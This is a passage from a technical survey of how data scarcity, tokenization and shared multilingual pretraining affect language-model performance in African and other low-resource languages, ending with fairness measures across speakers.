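Kreutzer and colleagues recruited 51 volunteers to check samples of up to 100 lines from 205 corpora in five public collections, including mC4 and CCAligned. The volunteers marked each line as usable, in the wrong language, not language at all, or, in the bilingual collections, wrongly translated. They found no usable lines in the samples from 15 corpora, and less than half of the sample was usable in 87. African languages were among the worst, including Bambara, Lingala, Luganda, Oromo, Shona, Somali,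 Tswana and Wolof. For 11 languages in CCAligned, more than 10% of the sampled lines were pornographic.

These faults were easy to see. When volunteers who did not speak a language judged whether lines from CCAligned were usable, they agreed with proficient speakers 79% of the time. Developers missed them because they tested their collections mainly on high-resource languages and because large languages dominate overall averages. In mC4, 93% of sentences were usable when the researchers weighted each language by its size, and 72% when they counted every language equally.

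The proportions in the audit may be out of date, because the five collections are older than FineWeb2, which was filtered more carefully. But a developer who used the Moroccan Arabic corpus without checking it would still repeat the mistake.

### What the surviving text is about

In 1,320 of FineWeb2's 1,868 corpora, more than half of the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites, mostly Bible sites. Only 203 corpora have at least 10,000 documents, and about 640 have 100 or fewer.

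The language identifier may add to the skew. For many languages, the only clean text available to train it was a Bible translation, so it is likely to recognise scripture more reliably than posts on a football forum. Penedo and colleagues list this Bible-heavy training data as one reason for the narrow range of sources, along with the lack of other text online.

News adds some variety in larger languages. The filter based on distinctive words was too strict for Nigerian Pidgin, which shares most of its vocabulary with English, so the team recovered pages whose web addresses contained terms such as "naija". Their examples of recovered pages are football reports, the BBC's Pidgin service and Wikipedia.

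A sentiment classifier for tweets has to handle language that is rare in scripture, encyclopedias and news reports. These texts contain few jokes, insults, abbreviations or complaints about phone companies, and their authors mostly keep to one language and its standard spelling. The Hausa tweet quoted earlier mixes Hausa with "luv" and the Arabic oath "wallah". A model could learn a lot of Hausa from religious text that contains almost nothing like this tweet.

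### Why fewer words mean worse guesses

During pretraining, a word that occurs often produces many small corrections to a model's parameters, and a rare word produces few. The effect of corpus size is easiest to see for a word that people use once in every million words:

| Corpus in FineWeb2 | Words | Expected occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| French | 221 billion | 221,000 |
| Icelandic | 1.7 billion | 1,700 |
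| Swahili | 570 million | 570 |
| Amharic | 240 million | 240 |

Three-quarters of the corpora in FineWeb2 have 1,000 documents or fewer. If those documents average about 470 words, as Swahili ones do, even the largest of these corpora has only 470,000 words, and our word is more likely to be missing from it than present. Unusual verb forms and word orders may also appear only a few times. Each form is rarer still in languages like Zulu, whose words have many more forms than English words do.

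Missing words do more harm when they are concentrated in particular subjects than when they are missing at random. A corpus of Bible translations either lacks words for bank transfers and vaccines or uses those words only in older senses. Adding another translation would hardly help, and repeating the small corpus many times during training doesn't add the missing subjects either.

A model that has seen too little of a language may reply in a different one. Azime and colleagues prompted GPT-4o in many African languages and used an automatic identifier to check the language of its replies. The model usually answered Swahili prompts in Swahili, but it often answered prompts in Fon, Tigrinya, Oromo or Bambara in the wrong language, frequently English. Identifiers are less reliable in these languages, so some of the recorded failures may be the identifier's mistakes.

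### How closely performance follows the amount of text

Ojewale and colleagues tested six open models on school mathematics problems in six languages. They machine-translated 100 English templates, had native speakers correct them, and filled in different names and numbers to make new problems. The table compares each language's share of the web snapshot with the score of the best model overall, Qwen3-8B:

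| Language | Share of snapshot | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| English | 43.37% | 86.8% |
| Spanish | 4.64% | 81.8% |
| French | 4.52% | 78.2% |
| Arabic | 0.66% | 78.8% |
| Hindi | 0.20% | 59.4% |
| Yoruba | 0.0009% | 13.8% |

French has almost seven times as much text as Arabic, but the model does no better in French. The score drops by 19 points from Arabic to Hindi and by 46 from Hindi to Yoruba. The amount of text seems to matter a great deal when a language has almost none, but little once it has plenty. Six languages are too few to establish the shape of the curve. The larger models in the previous section also do far better in African languages than this small one.

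In their readiness report, Azime and colleagues ranked 14 African languages by the amount of text in FineWeb2 and by GPT-4o's score relative to English. The rank correlation was 0.85 for topic classification and 0.64 for translation. The researchers advise caution because there are so few languages. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.64 across 14 languages is compatible with a true correlation between about 0.15 and 0.88.

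Some low scores have other likely causes. Gemini 2.0 did about as well in Amharic as in English at finding the topic of a sentence, but much worse at translation. Azime and colleagues suspect that its tokenizer handles the Ge'ez script badly. They attribute Yoruba's low translation scores to known faults in FLORES-200.

Document counts also don't measure text quality, which may weaken such correlations. For 21 languages, Kreutzer and colleagues compared their audit with the results of a translation model trained on similar web data. The quality of translation into English correlated at 0.66 with the number of sentences in a language and at 0.44 with the share of them that were usable. The product of the two, an estimate of the number of usable sentences, correlated at 0.73. The improvement over sentence count alone is small for a sample of 21, but it is in the expected direction and also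 appeared for translation out of English.

#### Separating text from linguistic distance

Languages with little text also tend to differ from English in grammar, so either the lack of text or the grammar could explain low scores. Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, estimated the two effects together. Native speakers translated 100 mathematics templates into 14 languages, adapting names, currencies and units. The researchers generated 20 problems from each template in each of the 15 languages, 30,000 in total, and tested open models of many sizes on them.

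They then fitted a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed. They measured a language's resources by the logarithm of its number of pages in Common Crawl, and its distance from English by comparing 103 grammatical features, such as word order. A model's size had the largest effect on its score. The language's resources had an effect of 0.77 and its distance from English −0.25.

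The units are log-odds per standard deviation, where the log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). If a model solves 70% of the problems in some language, its log-odds are ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85. In a language whose resources are one standard deviation lower, they fall to 0.85 − 0.77 = 0.08, or a 52% success rate. In a language with equal resources but one standard deviation further from English in grammar, they fall to 0.60, or 65%. By this estimate, the shortage of text lowers the success rate by 18 points and the grammatical distance lowers it by 5.

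The shortage hurts larger models less. For a model one standard deviation larger than average, the effect of resources falls from 0.77 to 0.50, and the same drop in resources lowers the success rate from 70% to 59%. Models that write out their reasoning before answering are also less affected. Neither size nor reasoning clearly helped with distant languages.

The gap came partly from misunderstanding the question and partly from errors models made while working out the answer. Enevoldsen and colleagues checked whether each model had picked out the right numbers, reached the right intermediate results, and given the right final answer. The effect of resources grew from 0.32 for the numbers to 0.45 for the intermediate results and 0.77 for the final answer.

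This evidence has two limits when applied to African languages. None of the 15 languages is from sub-Saharan Africa, and even Icelandic and Marathi, at the low end, have far more text than Yoruba. The distance measure also correlates with tokenization (0.8), since models split the words of more distant languages into more pieces. The −0.25 may therefore partly result from word splitting, which the next section covers.

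### What the correlations cannot show

None of these studies varied the amount of text to measure its effect. Languages with more text also tend to have wealthier speakers, more labelled data and more attention from developers, any of which could raise scores. Enevoldsen and colleagues acknowledge that a page count does not capture several components of a language's resources.

A page count is also only a stand-in for what a given model was trained on. The Olmo models, trained on about 90% English text, scored 25 to 42 points higher in English than in the other languages on average. For EuroLLM, with 50% English, the gap was 7 points. This fits the idea that the mix of training text matters, but the models also differ in their makers, ages and later training. Apertus, with 40% English, did worse in English than in the other languages, but this doesn't show that its multilingual data helped.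 Its largest version solved only 23% of the English problems, when the regression predicted 75%.

With resources, distance and the other language features included, the regression explained 92% of the differences in average difficulty between languages, but only 23% of the differences in how well individual models performed in individual languages. We can therefore use a page count to predict that Marathi will be harder than Danish, but not whether a specific model will be usable in Marathi.

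Some of the gap may not come from missing knowledge. Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, split a model's internal activity into thousands of patterns. They looked for patterns that appeared when the model solved a mathematics problem in English or Spanish but not when it failed the same problem in Thai, Korean, Vietnamese or Swahili. They then strengthened those patterns while the model worked in the weaker language. Without new training data, this closed an average of 25% to 33% of the gap for Gemma 2 9B on two mathematics tests.

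If the result holds up, the model already had some abilities that prompts in the weaker languages did not bring out. But the evidence is thin. On the harder test, with English as the reference, the method led to 3 more correct answers out of 311 in Thai, 10 more in Korean and 11 more in Vietnamese. In Vietnamese, strengthening randomly chosen patterns worked slightly better. The method also helped little where a model had little ability to bring out. Qwen2.5-7B solved 95.2% of the easier problems in English and 15.2% in Swahili, and the method raised the Swahili score to 19.6%, closing 6% of the gap.

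### Too few labels, and why so little is written

Labelled data is scarcer than raw text, and the supply differs greatly even within one dataset. AfriSenti has about 14,000 training tweets in Hausa and about 800 in Xitsonga, a language of southern Africa. If a slang word for "terrible" appears in one tweet out of 500, the Hausa set contains it about 28 times and the Xitsonga set once or twice. With so few examples, fine-tuning can't teach much vocabulary, so the classifier has to rely on what the encoder learned in pretraining.

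A shortage of labelled tests also makes the pretraining text worse. Penedo and colleagues tuned FineWeb2's filters by training models and testing them, which they could do only in languages with reliable tests. They examined 197 candidate tests in nine languages and kept 84. Swahili was the only one of the nine from sub-Saharan Africa, so nobody had checked the filters for the region's other languages, including Hausa and Wolof, against a model's performance in those languages. Even in languages with tests, text collected by specialists in one language sometimes produced a better model than text filtered by FineWeb2's automatic rules.

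Official languages and unsuitable keyboards discourage people from writing in African languages, and so does a shortage of things to read in them. In an informal questionnaire by Azime and colleagues, most respondents said it was hard to find anything online in their own language. This gives people another reason to write in English or French, which keeps web corpora in African languages small.

Many people also use these languages mainly in speech. Radio phone-ins, sermons and voice messages contain the everyday language that corpora lack, but a web crawler gets no text from them. Much of what people do type goes into private chats, which Common Crawl cannot copy, so a language that people use constantly on their phones may still be almost absent from the data.

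## What happens when many languages share one model

Few low-resource languages have enough text to train a model of their own, so developers usually pretrain one model on many languages. The languages share a vocabulary of tokens and a fixed number of parameters, and the model can use some of what it learned in one language when it works in another. Sharing a vocabulary mostly hurts low-resource languages. Sharing parameters probably hurts them less than researchers first thought. The main reason to include them in a shared model is that it can apply what it learned from other languages to them.

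### A vocabulary learned mostly from English

The most common algorithm for building a tokenizer's vocabulary starts with bytes, the units in which computers store text. It repeatedly finds the pair of adjacent tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text and merges it into a new token, until the vocabulary reaches a set size, such as 200,000. If most of the sample is English, most of the merges produce English words.

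*FIDEL* (2026), a study of tokenizers for Ethiopian languages, includes the Amharic sentence ልጁ መስታወቱን ሰበረ።, which means "The boy broke the mirror." The English has five words and the Amharic three, because Amharic expresses "the" with an ending on the noun. The Amharic sentence has 12 characters, counting the full stop but not the spaces, and computers store each of them as three bytes. A tokenizer with no Amharic in its vocabulary would cut the sentence into about 36 tokens.

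We can use average token counts to estimate how real tokenizers would split the sentence. In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) ran 11 tokenizers on the same FLORES-200 sentences in English and 19 African languages. GPT-5's tokenizer produced 1.22 tokens per English word and 8.97 per Amharic word. At those rates, the English sentence would take about 6 tokens and the Amharic one about 27. For GPT-4's older tokenizer, the Amharic estimate is 36, the same number as if the sentence were split into single bytes. For Google's Gemma 4, it is 9.

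The table shows how many times more tokens per word each language needs than English:

| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Llama 4 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 1.74 | 1.35 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Yoruba | 2.55 | 1.85 | 2.15 | 2.07 |
| Amharic | 9.68 | 7.36 | 3.05 | 2.47 |
| N'Ko | 8.82 | 8.92 | 8.86 | 8.73 |

Somide reads these ratios as how many times more tokens a language needs to say the same thing, which is right only if an Amharic text has as many words as its English translation. GPT-5's tokenizer splits the sentence about the mirror into 27 tokens in Amharic and 6 in English, a ratio of 4.5. *FIDEL*'s other example, "The students broke the chairs into pieces", has seven words in English and three in Amharic, and its token ratio is about 3. Amharic therefore needs several times as many tokens as English, but probably well under 7.36 times as many. The same correction applies to Zulu,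 which also has long words, and matters less for Yoruba, whose words are shorter.

#### What the extra tokens cost

Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token. According to Somide, Petrov and colleagues showed in 2023 that the same content can take up to about 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Ahia and colleagues, in *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023), linked these differences to prices in 22 languages and found that speakers of languages whose text splits into more tokens paid more for the same service.

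Somide calculates the yearly cost of a GPT-5 chat service that receives a million 1,000-word messages a month and replies at the same length. It is $183,000 in English, $339,000 in Yoruba and $1.35 million in Amharic. If *FIDEL*'s two sentences are typical, an Amharic service that handled the same content as the English one, rather than the same number of words, would cost about $600,000 to $800,000.

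A model can also process only a limited number of tokens at a time. A limit of 128,000 tokens allows about 105,000 words of English, 57,000 of Yoruba or 14,000 of Amharic. A conversation in Amharic therefore reaches the limit sooner, and the model then loses access to the start of it. Replies in Amharic also take longer, because the model writes one token at a time.

Doubling the number of tokens usually about doubles the cost of training. Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Token Tax* that it quadruples the cost, and part of a model's computation does grow with the square of the length of the text. But developers normally cut training text into pieces of a fixed length, so more tokens mean more pieces rather than longer ones.

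#### Scripts and tone marks

Somide's figures for Bambara, a language of Mali, separate the effect of the script from that of the language, because people write Bambara in both Latin letters and N'Ko, a West African alphabet. GPT-5's tokenizer uses 2.41 tokens per word for Bambara in Latin letters and 10.86 in N'Ko.

A larger vocabulary doesn't help a script unless some of the new tokens are in that script. Gemma 4 has a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens and needs 8.73 times as many tokens per word for N'Ko as for English. Qwen 3 has a vocabulary of only 152,000, but its ratio is 5.96, probably because some of its tokens cover N'Ko. For Llama 4, Meta enlarged the vocabulary from the previous version's 128,000 tokens to about 200,000 and used ten times as much multilingual text. The average ratio for Amharic and Tigrinya, which share a script, fell from 9.26 to 3.24.

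In Yoruba, the accents that mark tone distinguish words such as *ọkọ* ("husband"), *ọkọ̀* ("vehicle") and *ọkọ́* ("hoe"). The letter *ọ̀* has no single code in Unicode, the standard for digital text, so computers store it as two codes that take up five bytes, compared with one byte for a plain *o*. Many people also leave the marks out when they type, so one word occurs in several spellings, each less common than the word as a whole. This is probably part of why GPT-5's tokenizer uses 2.26 tokens per word for Yoruba and 1.64 for Hausa, though Somide did not measure the marks' effect separately. The tokenizer of BLOOM, a multilingual model from 2022, handles Yoruba much better, using only 1.36 times as many tokens per word as it does for English.

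Amharic has a further problem that merging cannot solve. An Amharic verb has a root of consonants, and the vowels around them change with the grammar. Each character stands for a consonant and a vowel together, so changing the vowel changes the character. The words for "he broke" (ሰበረ) and "they broke into pieces" (ሰባበሩ) have the same root, *s-b-r*, but share no pair of neighbouring characters. *What Do Tokenizer Comparisons Measure?* (2026) proves that no token made of whole characters can spell such a root in both forms. Its alternative tokenizer first splits every character into its consonant and vowel, so the root's consonants become separate symbols.

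#### Does the splitting make answers worse?

Lundin and colleagues compared tokens per word with accuracy for ten models on AfriMMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 16 African languages. They ran a separate regression for each model in each of five subjects, and in all 50, languages with more tokens per word had lower scores. Twelve of the results remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. In those 12, each extra token per word went with a drop of 8 to 18.5 percentage points.

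Somide ran a similar comparison for GPT-4o in 15 languages and found almost no correlation (0.04). This conflicts less with Lundin and colleagues' findings than it seems to, because none of their 12 significant results came from GPT-4o. Ten came from four smaller models (Aya 23, Phi-4, Pixtral and Qwen2.5).

Neither study can separate the effect of word splitting from that of a shortage of text, because a language that is rare in the training data is usually rare in the tokenizer's sample too. Somide's figures suggest that for a large model the shortage matters more than the splitting. Wolof text takes 1.52 times as many tokens as English, and Swahili 1.54, but GPT-4o averaged 37% in Wolof and 74% in Swahili. It averaged 59% in Amharic, which takes 7.36 times as many tokens as English.

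#### Adding tokens to a finished model

Developers can add tokens for a new language to an existing model, a step called vocabulary extension. The model represents each token with a list of numbers called an embedding, which a new token doesn't have yet. The simplest solution is to give each new token random numbers and continue pretraining.

Zheng (2026), in *Effective vocabulary expansion of multilingual language models for extremely low-resource languages*, added tokens to mBERT, an early multilingual encoder from Google, for seven languages it did not support, including Amharic. Zheng used a bilingual dictionary to find the English tokens closest in meaning to each new token, then averaged their embeddings to get the new token's starting embedding, giving more weight to the closer ones. The model then continued pretraining on text in the new language. Compared with starting from random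 embeddings, this raised scores by 0.54% in tagging parts of speech and by 2.60% in finding names, without noticeably harming the model's English.

These gains come only from the better starting point, so they don't show how much the extra vocabulary helps. Somide estimates that adding 10,000 to 50,000 tokens could reduce N'Ko's ratio from about 8.6 to between 2 and 3, but has not tested this. A model would still need N'Ko text to learn how to use the new tokens.

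### Many languages in the same parameters

XLM-R's developers reported in 2020 that adding languages to a model of fixed size helps at first, especially in low-resource languages, but eventually lowers its performance in all of them. They called this the curse of multilinguality.

Interference between languages could explain the curse of multilinguality. Training on different languages adjusts the same parameters and can push them in opposite directions. For example, Turkish usually puts the verb at the end of a sentence, while English puts it in the middle. A large model has enough parameters to represent both patterns, but a small one represents each less well. Another, simpler possible cause is that when the total amount of training text is fixed, each added language leaves less for the others.

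#### How strong the curse is

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured the curse with some of their 774 training runs. They measured a model's loss, the average penalty for its wrong guesses on text it has not seen, and fitted this formula:

$$L = L_\infty + A\,\frac{K^{0.11}}{N^{\alpha}} + B\,\frac{K^{-0.04}}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here *K* is the number of languages, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens in the language being tested. *L*<sub>∞</sub> is the loss that no model could avoid, and the other letters are constants. The middle term is the loss from having too few parameters, which grows as languages are added. The last term is the loss from having too little text in the tested language, which shrinks as languages are added because they make up for some of the missing text.

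Going from 1 language to 100, with the same number of parameters and the same amount of text per language, increases the middle term by 66% and reduces the last term by 17%. Longpre and colleagues call this a mild curse. A larger model reduces it, because *N* is in the denominator of the term that grows.

They also used the formula to work out how a model could serve four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them. The way that takes the least computation is to make the model 1.4 times as large and train it on 2.74 times as much text. This takes 3.8 times as much computation, slightly less than training four separate models. Each language then needs 32% less text than before.

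These experiments gave every language an equal share of the text. Developers can't do that with Yoruba and French unless they repeat the Yoruba text many times or throw away most of the French.

#### From 25 languages to 400

Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, found no significant curse. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 40% of them English, and spread the rest over the 25, 50, 100, 200 or 400 largest languages in FineWeb2. In one set of runs, each language had its natural share of the text. In another, they raised the shares of smaller languages. The table shows the effect on English:

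| Languages | Loss, natural shares | Test score, natural shares | Loss, raised shares | Test score, raised shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 50.1 | 2.675 | 43.2 |
| 100 | 2.682 | 49.3 | 2.687 | 43.8 |
| 400 | 2.678 | 49.6 | 2.707 | 42.1 |

The number of languages made no clear difference to the test scores, which have a margin of error of about 1.9 points. The loss in the larger non-English languages also stayed stable with natural shares, but with raised shares it increased by up to 0.1 as the number of languages grew from 25 to 400. Foroutan and colleagues attribute this increase to noisy text in the smallest languages, which fits the state of FineWeb2's Moroccan Arabic corpus. The increase was smaller when they kept the amount of text in the original languages fixed and added text in the new languages to it.

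This is weaker evidence against the curse than it sounds. When languages keep their natural shares of the data, the extra ones add hardly any text. If African languages make up about the same share of the tokens as they do of FineWeb2's documents, under 0.5%, they supplied at most about 300 million of the 60 billion non-English tokens. That is unlikely to have damaged the model's English. The result also doesn't show how well the model learned the added languages.

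The two studies are therefore compatible. Longpre and colleagues gave languages equal shares of the training data and found a small loss in performance, while Foroutan and colleagues found no loss when small languages made up almost none of the data. Adding a low-resource language is unlikely to make a model much worse in other languages, but a developer who gives it a large enough share to matter will probably have to make the model somewhat larger.

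Foroutan and colleagues also tested whether a larger share of English hurts performance in other languages, this time with 30 languages and models of 1.1 and 3 billion parameters. When they fixed the total at 100 billion tokens, the loss in other languages stayed fairly stable until English reached about 40%, then rose. When they kept 90 billion non-English tokens and added English on top, performance in the other languages did not drop even when English made up 60% of the total, so the amount of text in those languages mattered more than its share.

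Researchers also tried to reduce interference by changing the order in which models saw the languages. Some models saw only English for the first quarter of training, others started with English, Arabic, Chinese and Russian, and the rest saw every language from the beginning. The smaller languages ended up with about the same loss in every case.

### What one language contributes to another

Despite these drawbacks, a shared model offers the benefit of cross-lingual transfer. Longpre and colleagues measured this transfer by training 2-billion-parameter models on pairs of languages. Suppose a model trained only on Hindi reaches a certain loss after 42 billion tokens. A model trained on equal parts Hindi and English needs 84 billion tokens to see the same amount of Hindi. If it reaches the same loss after only 63 billion, English has helped, and the transfer score is (84 − 63) / 42 = 0.5. If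 it needs more than 84 billion, English has interfered with Hindi and the score is negative.

One study measured 80 language pairs directly and estimated the rest of a 38-by-38 table from other training results. The average score was −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different scripts, so adding a second language usually slowed learning, but less so when the scripts matched. This is probably because languages with the same script can share tokens, such as names and borrowed words. Being in the same language family also helped, but less than sharing a script. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main chart, more than any other language. How much one language helped another didn't predict how much the second helped the first.

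The negative averages do not show that a low-resource language is better off alone. The experiment compares adding a second language with adding more text in the first, which is possible only if that text exists. A Swahili model would have to train on all the Swahili in FineWeb2 dozens of times to reach 42 billion tokens.

#### English as a pivot

A pivot is a language with plenty of text that helps a model learn the others in the mix. Foroutan and colleagues tested whether a close relative makes the best pivot, using English, Russian or both with two groups of languages, one Slavic and one written in Cyrillic. English and Russian worked about equally well when the pivot made up no more than half of the text. At 60% or more, when the other languages had little text of their own, Russian was slightly better. A mixture of the two was best throughout.

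English may do so well because English web text is varied and relatively clean. But the Russian result suggests that relatedness matters more when a language has very little text. Most African languages have very little, and none has nearly as much as Russian.

#### Reasoning in English

Models that write out their reasoning before they answer usually do so in English, whatever the language of the question. In *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025) made several open models reason in the language of the question instead, by instructing them to and by writing the first words of their reasoning. On MGSM's school mathematics problems, the models were generally more accurate when they reasoned in English, and the advantage was larger in lower-resource languages. The advantage was larger still on graduate-level science questions, although less so in Danish, which has more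 text than the Indian languages in that test.

To reason in English, the model must first understand the question, and Saji and colleagues checked how often this step went wrong. They had another model judge the wrong answers of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the company behind Qwen. On MGSM, translation mistakes explained 77% of the wrong answers in low-resource languages, compared with 30% in high-resource ones, so the model had often misread a problem it could solve.

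Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, found a similar limit for grammar. They used pairs of sentences that differ only in one ending, like "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", and checked whether models gave the correct one a higher probability. Their test covers 101 languages, which they grouped by the amount of web text. These are the average scores of the largest models from six families, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, before any training to follow instructions:

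| Web text in the language | Languages | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 billion tokens | 7 | 97.9% |
| 1 to 100 billion | 38 | 93.9% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 83.2% |
| 10 million or less | 36 | 65.3% |

Guessing would give 50%. The last group includes extinct languages such as Gothic, so its results may understate how well the models handle living languages. Even so, training on enormous amounts of English, French and Russian taught these models little about verb endings in languages that were rare in their training data. Unlike arithmetic and science, word endings differ between languages, so a model has to learn them from text in the language itself or in a close relative.

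### One language or many

Developers who want a model for a single low-resource language have three options. They can use a multilingual model as it is, pretrain a new model on that language alone, or continue pretraining a multilingual model on text in that language.

In 2024, Chang, Arnett and colleagues tested monolingual pretraining with Goldfish, a set of small generative models with up to 125 million parameters, each pretrained on one of 350 languages. In 98 of the 204 languages in FLORES-200, Goldfish predicted text better, as measured by perplexity, than BLOOM, XGLM and another multilingual model, all more than ten times larger. However, the large multilingual models were clearly better on reasoning tests. A small monolingual model can therefore be the better choice for tasks that depend on the form of the language, such as ranking possible transcriptions of speech, but a poor choice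 for answering questions.

The models Goldfish was compared with had no extra training in the target language. For eight languages, Longpre and colleagues compared training 2-billion-parameter models from scratch on one language with continuing to pretrain a massively multilingual model on that language. They had trained the multilingual model with UniMax, a method that evens out the languages' shares of the training data. Continuing from the multilingual model was better at first. Training from scratch overtook it only after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language.

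No African language comes close to that. At about two tokens per word, FineWeb2's 570 million words of Swahili are roughly 1.1 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the lower figure. Smaller models have a lower threshold, but according to Longpre and colleagues' formula, a model the size of the largest Goldfish would still need about 24 to 47 billion tokens, more than 20 times the Swahili corpus. This estimate extrapolates a long way from their main comparison, but the conclusion would hold even if the estimate had a large error.

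The results show fairly clearly when each option works best. Pretraining from scratch on one language works best when the language has hundreds of billions of tokens, as French does. It can also predict text better than a larger, unadapted multilingual model that barely covers the language. Continuing to pretrain a multilingual model works best in nearly all other cases where there is usable text, as researchers did when they made AfroXLMR from XLM-R. When a language has almost no text, developers have little choice but to use the multilingual model as it is, and should expect it to be better at reasoning than at writing in that language.

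A separate model's vocabulary can fit its language, an advantage that these comparisons can hide. Longpre and colleagues trained models on one language with either a vocabulary made for that language or a multilingual one. The models with the multilingual vocabulary needed more computation to reach the same loss. Extending an adapted model's vocabulary could give it some of the same benefit.

#### Translating into Lingala

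Few studies have directly compared monolingual and multilingual pretraining for an African language. One is *Pretraining Strategies using Monolingual and Parallel Data for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (Nguepi Nguefack, Finkelstein and Sakayo, 2025). The researchers pretrained several small models and fine-tuned each to translate from English into Lingala, a language of the two Congos. They had 143,000 Lingala sentences and 388,000 English-Lingala sentence pairs. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one on a scale of 0 to 100.

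| Languages in pretraining | BLEU |
|---|---|
| English and Lingala | 21.0 |
| Lingala, Afrikaans, Swahili, Zulu and a little English (10 MB) | 21.8 |
| The same with more English (112 MB) | 25.2 |
| Lingala only | 25.3 |
| Lingala, Afrikaans, Swahili and Zulu | 27.4 |
| mBART: 25 languages, without Lingala | 28.5 |
| AfroBART: 8 African languages, with Lingala | 29.3 |

The researchers trained the models in the first five rows themselves, and pretraining included translation for all but the Lingala-only model. So the 2-point gain from adding three African languages may come partly from the translation training. Puzzlingly, a small amount of English did more harm than a larger amount. The researchers trained all their models for 100,000 steps or on a similar schedule. Each result seems to come from a single run, so differences of a point or two could be chance.

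The strongest evidence for multilingual pretraining comes from mBART, an existing model that was not pretrained on Lingala. It scored higher than all five new models, including the one pretrained only on Lingala. It is also larger and was trained on far more text, and a developer who starts from scratch with 143,000 sentences has neither advantage. AfroBART, which was pretrained on African languages including Lingala, scored slightly higher than mBART.

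#### A best case in Luxembourg

Luxembourgish has only about 400,000 speakers, but it should be an easy language for transfer because it is closely related to German, has borrowed many words from French, uses the Latin script and has government support. In *Why Low-Resource NLP Needs More Than Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) draw on several of their own studies to show that transfer still falls short. Large models write noticeably worse Luxembourgish than German or French and often confuse it with German.

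One solution is to train on parallel text (sentences paired with their translations), which helps a model connect the two languages. But much of the parallel text labeled as Luxembourgish is in another language. Philippy and colleagues ran a language identifier on the Luxembourgish side of four English–Luxembourgish collections. It did not identify 0.8% of the sentences in WikiMatrix as Luxembourgish, compared with 21% in NLLB, 70% in KDE4 and 99% in CCMatrix.

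They built a cleaner collection from a Luxembourg news publisher that writes in Luxembourgish, French and English. Automatic tools had failed on this source because the three versions are on different websites and the articles are often not exact translations. The team first matched articles on the same subject published within three days of each other, then looked for matching sentences. A program could do most of the matching, but someone who knew the publisher had to set the rules.

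Philippy and colleagues found something similar with instruction data, the example requests and good replies that developers use to teach a model to follow instructions. Other researchers had asked a model to write the requests in Luxembourgish, and many were clumsy or inaccurate. Philippy and colleagues kept the Luxembourgish replies, which came from real texts, but had the model write the requests in English, French or German. Putting these mixed-language examples in prompts led to better Luxembourgish answers than using the all-Luxembourgish ones.

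In Chen and Jumelet's grammar test, scores were slightly higher when a sentence was introduced by a line in its own language (84.0%) than by a line in English (83.6%). With no introduction, the score was 81.9%. This seems to conflict with the Luxembourgish experiments, but the introductory line only named the language. In the Luxembourgish experiments, the model had to understand a request and act on it, which it did better in a language it knew well.

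Philippy and colleagues conclude that transfer and language-specific work depend on each other. They offer examples more than a controlled comparison, but the Lingala results and the 144-billion-token threshold support the same view. Philippy and colleagues also suggest that Luxembourgish is close to the upper limit of how much transfer can help a low-resource language. Luxembourgish is closely related to German, which has abundant text, and most African languages have no such relative. Zulu's nearest relatives, for example, include Xhosa and Swati, which are also low-resource languages.

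## What the imbalance means for fairness between speakers

Someone who asks a chatbot a question in Yoruba will probably use more paid tokens than someone who asks in English, and the answer will probably be worse. Most people would call that unfair, though they may not agree on what a fair service would look like. Funders and developers have to decide what they consider fair, because they can't improve every language at once.

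### Four standards of fairness

By the simplest standard, a model is fair to speakers of Yoruba and English if it scores equally well in both languages on the same items. But the language gap can also shrink because a model is worse in English, which is mostly why GPT-4.1's gap shrank, and speakers of African languages gain nothing from that.

Another standard is equal cost for the same service. Companies charge by the token, and Amharic needs more tokens than English for the same text, so a charity whose budget pays for 1,000 English-speaking users of a chat service could pay for only about 230 to 300 Amharic-speaking ones. A company could fix this by charging per request instead, without changing the model. English speakers would then subsidise Amharic speakers, which some people would consider unfair, and the Amharic answers would be no better.

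A minimum standard is less demanding because it allows a service to work better in English as long as it is useful in every language, for example by translating the instructions on a medicine without a dangerous mistake. To apply it, developers need to agree on the minimum level and test for it in every language, but most languages have no test. Developers also can't rely on averages alone, because a model that behaves safely 99% of the time in nine languages and 50% of the time in a tenth still averages 94%. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) therefore discusses judging a model by its worst language as well as by its average.

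Finally, a funder might want to maximize the total benefit across all speakers. A small improvement in Hausa, with 77 million speakers, can then be worth more than a large one in a language with 10,000. But the smaller language may never be funded.

### Counting speakers or counting languages

Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, turned the last of these ideas into a measure that also allows for the opposite view, that every language counts equally. They start with utility, the benefit that speakers of a language *l* get from a technology:

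$$u_l = \frac{\text{performance}_l}{\text{best possible performance}}$$

A system's utility is its score divided by the best possible score or, when that is unknown, by the best score in any language. For translation, the best score was a BLEU of 70, between Serbian and Croatian, so a system that scores 35 has a utility of 0.5.

Next, they give each language a share of the world's demand, which depends on its number of speakers *n* and an exponent τ between 0 and 1. The overall measure *M* is the average utility, weighted by these shares:

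$$d_l = \frac{n_l^{\tau}}{\sum_{l'} n_{l'}^{\tau}} \qquad\qquad M_\tau = \sum_l d_l \cdot u_l$$

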